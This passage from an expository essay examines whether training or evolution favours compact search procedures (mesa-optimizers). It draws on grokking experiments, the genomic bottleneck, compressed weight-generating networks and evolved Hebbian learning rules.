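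The size at which the two times are equal was a good guide to where consistent grokking began. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had almost the same order (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking typically began 32% below the predicted size. The prediction was better than one based only on whether the data would fit in the network. Extending the fitted formulas to larger primes suggested that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was only roughly right, since the researchers still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

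The result is less secure under other training conditions. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both sizes in only 19 of 42 combinations of prime and weight decay. In those 19, adding the crossing point did not detectably improve a prediction based on the prime and weight decay alone. The comparison is also not fully independent, because the time to generalize and the delay come from the same training runs.

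Even so, the experiment changes how to interpret the results on real text. A network may generalize because it has run out of room, but one with spare room may generalize too. According to Varma and colleagues, the general method eventually prevails over memorization because it needs smaller weights. In Song and Ye's smaller networks, it prevails from the start because it is quicker to learn. Vendrov could therefore be right that a network is over-parameterized, and training could still lead it to a compact algorithm.

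Division is a useful case for the debate about search because a natural way to do it is to try every value of *c* and keep the one that fits. In Python, this takes about 35 characters (`[c for c in range(p)if b*c%p==a][0]`). A theorem about prime numbers gives the same answer directly in 12 characters (`a*b**(p-2)%p`). Pressure for short programs would favour this formula, which compares no candidates. Neither program describes what the networks learned. They may instead have learned a trigonometric method like the one for addition, since division by a non-zero number can also be turned into steps around a circle.

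### Predicting when a network memorizes

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts which strategy a transformer will use from each strategy's complexity and how well it fits the data. In one of the paper's three tasks, the training data come from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of balls. The network sees a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next.

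A memorizing strategy stores the mixture in every training urn, identifies which urns could have produced the balls so far, and averages their predictions. It does best on the training urns but badly on new ones. A general strategy counts the balls of each type in the sequence and predicts from those counts. It stores no mixtures and works for any urn.

With few urns, the networks memorized. With many, they used the general strategy. At intermediate numbers, they often began with the general strategy and switched to memorizing after more training, which is the reverse of grokking. Wurgaft and colleagues describe all these changes with one formula for the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing:

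γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*M*ᵝ − *G*ᵝ).

Here *N* is the amount of training and Δ*L* is how much better the memorizing strategy predicts the training data. *M* and *G* are the complexities of the memorizing and general strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each with standard software. They obtained α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour.

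Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network uses the simpler strategy. With more training, memorizing's advantage in prediction grows and can outweigh its extra complexity. How long this takes depends on α. If α were one half, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before the network switches to memorizing. When there are so many urns that both strategies make almost the same predictions, Δ*L* is close to zero and the network may never switch.

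The formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including in conditions the researchers had not used to fit it. In a task based on linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. This is some of the best evidence that training trades off program length against accuracy. However, the evidence is limited to tasks with two main strategies, and the researchers caution that a program's length is only a rough guide to its complexity for a transformer.

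The exponent β determines how much complexity matters. Suppose the memorizing strategy takes 10,000 bits and the general one takes 400. The difference in the formula is 9,600 when β is 1, but only 100 − 20 = 80 when β is one half. Wurgaft and colleagues found that as they made the networks wider, β fell and the networks memorized more. In these experiments, extra capacity weakened the preference for simplicity. This counts against Hubinger's suggestion that larger networks tend to find simpler solutions, at least when the amount and variety of data stay the same.

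The urn task also shows that a preference for short descriptions need not lead to search. The memorizing strategy resembles a search because it compares every stored urn with the evidence, although it averages the candidates instead of choosing one. The general strategy only counts, and when a preference for short descriptions decided between the two strategies, it favoured counting.

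## The genomic bottleneck in evolution

Training can lead a neural network to a compact method even when the network has plenty of room to memorize. Evolution works under a much tighter limit. Natural selection can change the brain an animal starts life with only by changing its genome, and the human genome holds far too little information to list every connection in a human brain. Zador (2019) calls this gap the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*. Some people in the debate about search think it helps explain why humans plan and why trained networks might not.

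### Bits in the genome and bits in the brain

The human genome has about three billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each carries at most two bits, and the whole genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to means picking one out of 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits. Listing all 10¹⁴ connections this way takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

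Both figures depend on generous assumptions. The genome encodes much more than the brain's wiring, and if only 1% of it concerned wiring, 60 million bits would be available. The brain figure leaves out the strength of each connection, which would add a few bits per connection, although Zador thinks that noise makes precise strengths unimportant. The brain figure is also the number of bits needed to list an arbitrary wiring diagram, but many connections may be interchangeable or form through experience, and a genome doesn't need to specify those.

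Some animals have no such gap. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a grid recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others has about 91,000 entries. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits, enough to store the grid more than 2,000 times. Zador describes such a genome as able to hold a lookup table of connections.

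A larger brain needs wiring rules instead. A single rule, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", produces a grid of any size. The human cortex may consist largely of copies of one standard circuit, which would also shorten the instructions.

### The inference from genomes to planning

Evolution selects strings of DNA, which determine the brain's structure only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. It puts pressure on evolution to compress the brain's structure, which they suggest might favour mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such funnel. They mention one possible exception, a system that learns a single policy for designing many different networks.

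In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov uses the same contrast to argue that the genomic bottleneck makes evolution a special case. He is responding to the argument that, since evolution produced humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, gradient descent might also produce networks that search.

Genomes also avoid a problem that search faces in networks without loops, where each repetition of a step needs its own weights. A genome can encode a circuit once and development can then build a thousand copies of it, so repeating a step doesn't require a longer genome. This makes the compression argument more plausible for evolution than for an ordinary transformer.

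But the limit on genome size rules out only the full list of connections. A million bits of heuristics would take up less than 2% of the 60 million bits in the cautious estimate above, so the limit alone would not favour a 2,000-bit search procedure over them. A shorter description does have another advantage, because it leaves less useful DNA for selection to protect from harmful mutations, but neither Vendrov nor Hubinger and colleagues estimate how strong this pressure is.

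Zador notes that genome size isn't fixed. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human one, which he takes as a hint that a small genome is an advantage as well as a constraint. Even a genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.

Computation time also matters in evolution. An animal that compares every escape route before it moves is more likely to be caught by a predator. Selection therefore favours fast behaviour as well as short instructions, and the pressure for speed works against search.

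A short recipe can also require search while the network is being formed, rather than when the animal makes decisions. One of Zador's examples of a simple wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Following this very short rule takes an enormous search, but the resulting network may play without searching. Similarly, a genome could specify a long learning process that leaves the adult with a collection of fast habits.

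### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial version of the bottleneck. A small "genomic" network generates the weights of a much larger network that does the task. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it once for each pair produces all the weights.

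In the simplest test, the large network had to recognize handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 800 neurons in its hidden layer. A pixel's label gave its position in the image. The procedure was as follows:

1. Start the large network with random weights.
2. Train it briefly on the task, using 10,000 images.
3. Train the small network to predict the large network's new weights from the neuron labels.
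4. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's predictions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 500 times in all.

The small network has too few parameters to memorize the weights, so it has to capture regularities in them. Each new round of training starts from weights with those regularities. Over many rounds, the process searches for a large network that does the task well and whose weights the small network can encode. For digits, the small networks had a total of 1,973 parameters and the large network had 636,010, a 322-fold compression.

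The researchers then measured how well the large network performed with generated weights and no further training.

| Task | Compression | Performance before further training | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% correct | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% correct | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361 times | 56% correct | 89% |
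| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500 times | Nearly the full score | Full score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 4.9 times | Close to the full score | Full score |

Random weights get about 10% of the digits and photographs right. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task reduced accuracy to that level, so the small network had learned how to arrange the weights and not just how large they should be. These ratios are based on parameter counts, which are only a rough substitute for bits. Even the highest ratio is far below the factor of 600,000 in Zador's estimate for the human brain.

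Shuvaev and colleagues expected compression to extract features that would also help with new tasks. But a network that started with weights generated for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

Transfer worked better from photographs. A network that started with weights generated for the ten categories learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. Ordinary transfer, which copies all the trained weights, did equally well but carried over 92 times as many parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version was faster, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

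Compression also helped the running robot. Without it, the robot often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned a high score but worked badly when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. Robots with compressed networks ran in the conventional way and adapted to the higher gravity much faster.

Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck helps transfer on complex tasks but not on simple ones. Their results fit this conclusion but cover very few pairs of tasks. Another possible explanation is that digits and clothing have less in common than photographs and house numbers do.

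Unlike real evolution, the method trains the small network on weights that the large network learned, as if a parent's experience could rewrite its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after an early theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired, and accept that it is biologically unrealistic. They argue that natural selection can have a similar effect more slowly. If learning a behaviour quickly helps animals survive, selection can gradually make more of the behaviour innate, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

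### Compressed wiring without planning

These experiments show that a very narrow channel can carry good reactive behaviour, but not that compression leads to planning. The digit and photograph networks are classifiers. The video-game network converts a screen image into a value for each of nine actions in a single pass, and its compressed version has the same layers in the same order. The robot's network turns the positions and speeds of its joints into forces, much like the controllers that Vendrov contrasts with search. Because the researchers fixed the design of each network in advance, compression was unlikely to produce a planner.

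Maxwell's distinction between a compressible system and a compressed one applies here too. A few thousand parameters can generate the digit network's weights, but the network that labels the images still has all 636,010 of them. A short genome could likewise expand into a very large set of heuristics.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to networks that need memory. Their network reads a sequence of binary digits and has to output whether the last two contain an odd or even number of 1s, then the last three, and so on. For each extra digit, they added a copy of the same module of neurons. They either trained the connections between modules directly or trained a small network to generate them.

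With 80 neurons in each module and tasks of up to 40 digits, the direct method has to learn about 243,000 connections between modules. The generating network needs only about 3,000 parameters, and this number hardly grows as the task gets longer. It also produced nearly the same connections between every pair of neighbouring modules, whereas the directly trained connections had nothing in common across pairs. With smaller modules, the generated networks withstood random changes to their weights better than the directly trained ones did.

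Compression here led to a repeated step, which the funnel argument relies on to make search compact. But this step keeps track of earlier digits and doesn't compare candidates. As with the sequences in the epiplexity experiments, a long computation can have a short description without being a search.

### Other species have small genomes too

If a narrow genome were enough to produce search, search should be much more common in nature. Plants also inherit everything through a genome, and Hubinger and colleagues describe them as following heuristics that evolution selected in advance. They attribute this to the wide range of conditions over which selection was spread, which meant the heuristics had to be simple, rather than to compression.

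*C. elegans* is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its genome has room for its whole wiring diagram. Other mammals are a better comparison, because mammalian genomes are generally too small to list every connection in the brain. The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so the bottleneck cannot explain by itself why humans plan more than mice do. It might still favour search in animals whose brains are large enough for it, but brain size or way of life would then have to explain the difference between species.

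Much complex behaviour that involves no obvious planning can also be encoded in the genome despite the bottleneck. Related species of deer mice dig burrows with very different tunnels, and young mice raised by foster parents of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. Zador draws almost the opposite lesson from the one in the search debate, arguing that most animal behaviour comes from wiring already shaped by evolution, not from clever general-purpose algorithms.

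He explains learning mainly as a response to changes in the environment. Evolution can give a fruit-eating animal a tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to learn where the local fruit grows. Even with a genome of unlimited size, it would still have to learn this, because the groves differ from place to place and from one generation to the next. Where conditions stay the same, an animal that performs well from birth has the advantage over one that needs a month to learn.

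### Short rules for learning

Learning is nevertheless the most promising candidate for a compact recipe, because a short rule can shape a very large brain. In Hebbian learning, a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. One general form of the rule is

Δ*w* = η(*Axy* + *Bx* + *Cy* + *D*),

where *x* and *y* are the activities of the two neurons, Δ*w* is the change in the connection's weight, and evolution sets the five numbers η, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*.

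Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved such rules for a simulated racing car and a four-legged robot. Each network began every attempt with random weights, and the rules turned these into good ones within 30 to 80 time steps. The network received no reward signal and compared no alternative actions or weights. It therefore learned from experience without search, even in a fairly broad sense of "search".

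These networks had a separate rule for every connection, however, so the recipe was not short. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) made many connections share a few rules, expecting this to help the networks adapt to new conditions. But on the standard robot, networks with shared rules covered an average distance near zero, compared with 928 for networks with a rule for each connection. A different optimization method raised the average for shared rules to 555.

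Palm and colleagues blame a chicken-and-egg problem. It is hard to improve a rule before knowing which connections will use it, and hard to assign connections to rules that do not yet work. Hubinger and colleagues raised a similar concern about whether gradient descent can reach a search procedure by small steps.

Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided the problem by repeatedly merging similar rules and continuing the evolution. They began with 12,288 rules, one for each connection, and ended with 384. The robot then did better than before with body shapes not used in training. The merged rules alone take up 1/32 of the original space, but the genome would also have to record which rule each connection uses, at about 8.6 bits per connection. If each number in a rule takes 32 bits, the whole description is about 12 times smaller than the original.

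The result supports the idea that fewer rules can generalize better, but networks with fixed weights did about as well when Pedersen and Risi added noise during training, so robust behaviour did not require a small set of learning rules. More rules also sometimes help. *Born to Learn* (2017), a survey of evolved networks that learn, describes a simple navigation experiment in which agents with ten types of learning rule performed better, even though evolution had more possibilities to explore.

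A learning rule can be far shorter than any of these. Pedersen and Risi mention one with only ten parameters, which David Chalmers evolved. A Hebbian rule with no objective does not make an animal a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, but a rule that adjusts the brain to reduce some internal error comes much closer. Evolution can also produce the second kind. *Born to Learn* describes networks that Nolfi and Parisi evolved in 1993, which generated their own error signal and used it to adjust their weights.

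### Faster learning without a bottleneck

Evolution might favour good learners even if genomes were large enough to list every connection. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this case. In each generation, every network trains on the task, and those that perform best after training have the most offspring. The offspring inherit all the weights their parents had before training, with small random mutations. The weights are therefore passed on without compression, and the changes made by training are not inherited.

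In one task, the networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. An ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks needed 148, although they were no better at the task before training.

Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed photograph networks started with high accuracy, but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Midler and Vazquez's networks started with no ability and learned about ten times as fast. In these simulations, the bottleneck produced innate skill, while selection for performance after training produced fast learning. If the same holds in nature, fast learning is not good evidence of pressure for short descriptions.

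This doesn't settle the question because the tasks and methods differ too much, and eLife's assessment calls the preprint's evidence incomplete. Part of the speed-up may also come from mutation making the starting weights larger, which can by itself make a network of this type learn faster. The networks' weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and 4,000 rounds of mutation would typically move a weight by about 0.6 even without selection.

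### Usefulness and culture

The commenter who used steam engines to argue against Vendrov also thought Vendrov overestimated the importance of the genomic bottleneck. In the commenter's view, humans search because it is useful, and we would have been much less successful without it. Hubinger and colleagues likewise write that human survival on the savanna seems to have benefited from mesa-optimization. If they are right, selection would have favoured search in humans even with unlimited genomes. Evolution would then be a reason to expect search in any trained system that can run it and whose task rewards it, with or without a bottleneck.

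Vendrov instead credited language and imitation. Another commenter put more weight on brain size, citing a threefold increase in brainpower and the role of sweating in keeping a large brain cool. The brain-size explanation fits well with a small genome, because an instruction to build more copies of an existing circuit is hardly longer than one to build fewer.

Culture also gives humans a way around the bottleneck. A young monkey can learn a great deal by watching its parents, but humans pass on far more. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, puts the contrast too strongly, arguing that in other species only the genome carries information from one generation to the next, because what each animal has learned is lost when it dies. A person who learns from a teacher to plan a journey on a map, or to think several moves ahead in chess, gains a search procedure that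 never had to be encoded in DNA.

Some of the human ability to search may therefore come from teaching, in which case compression of the genome does not explain it.
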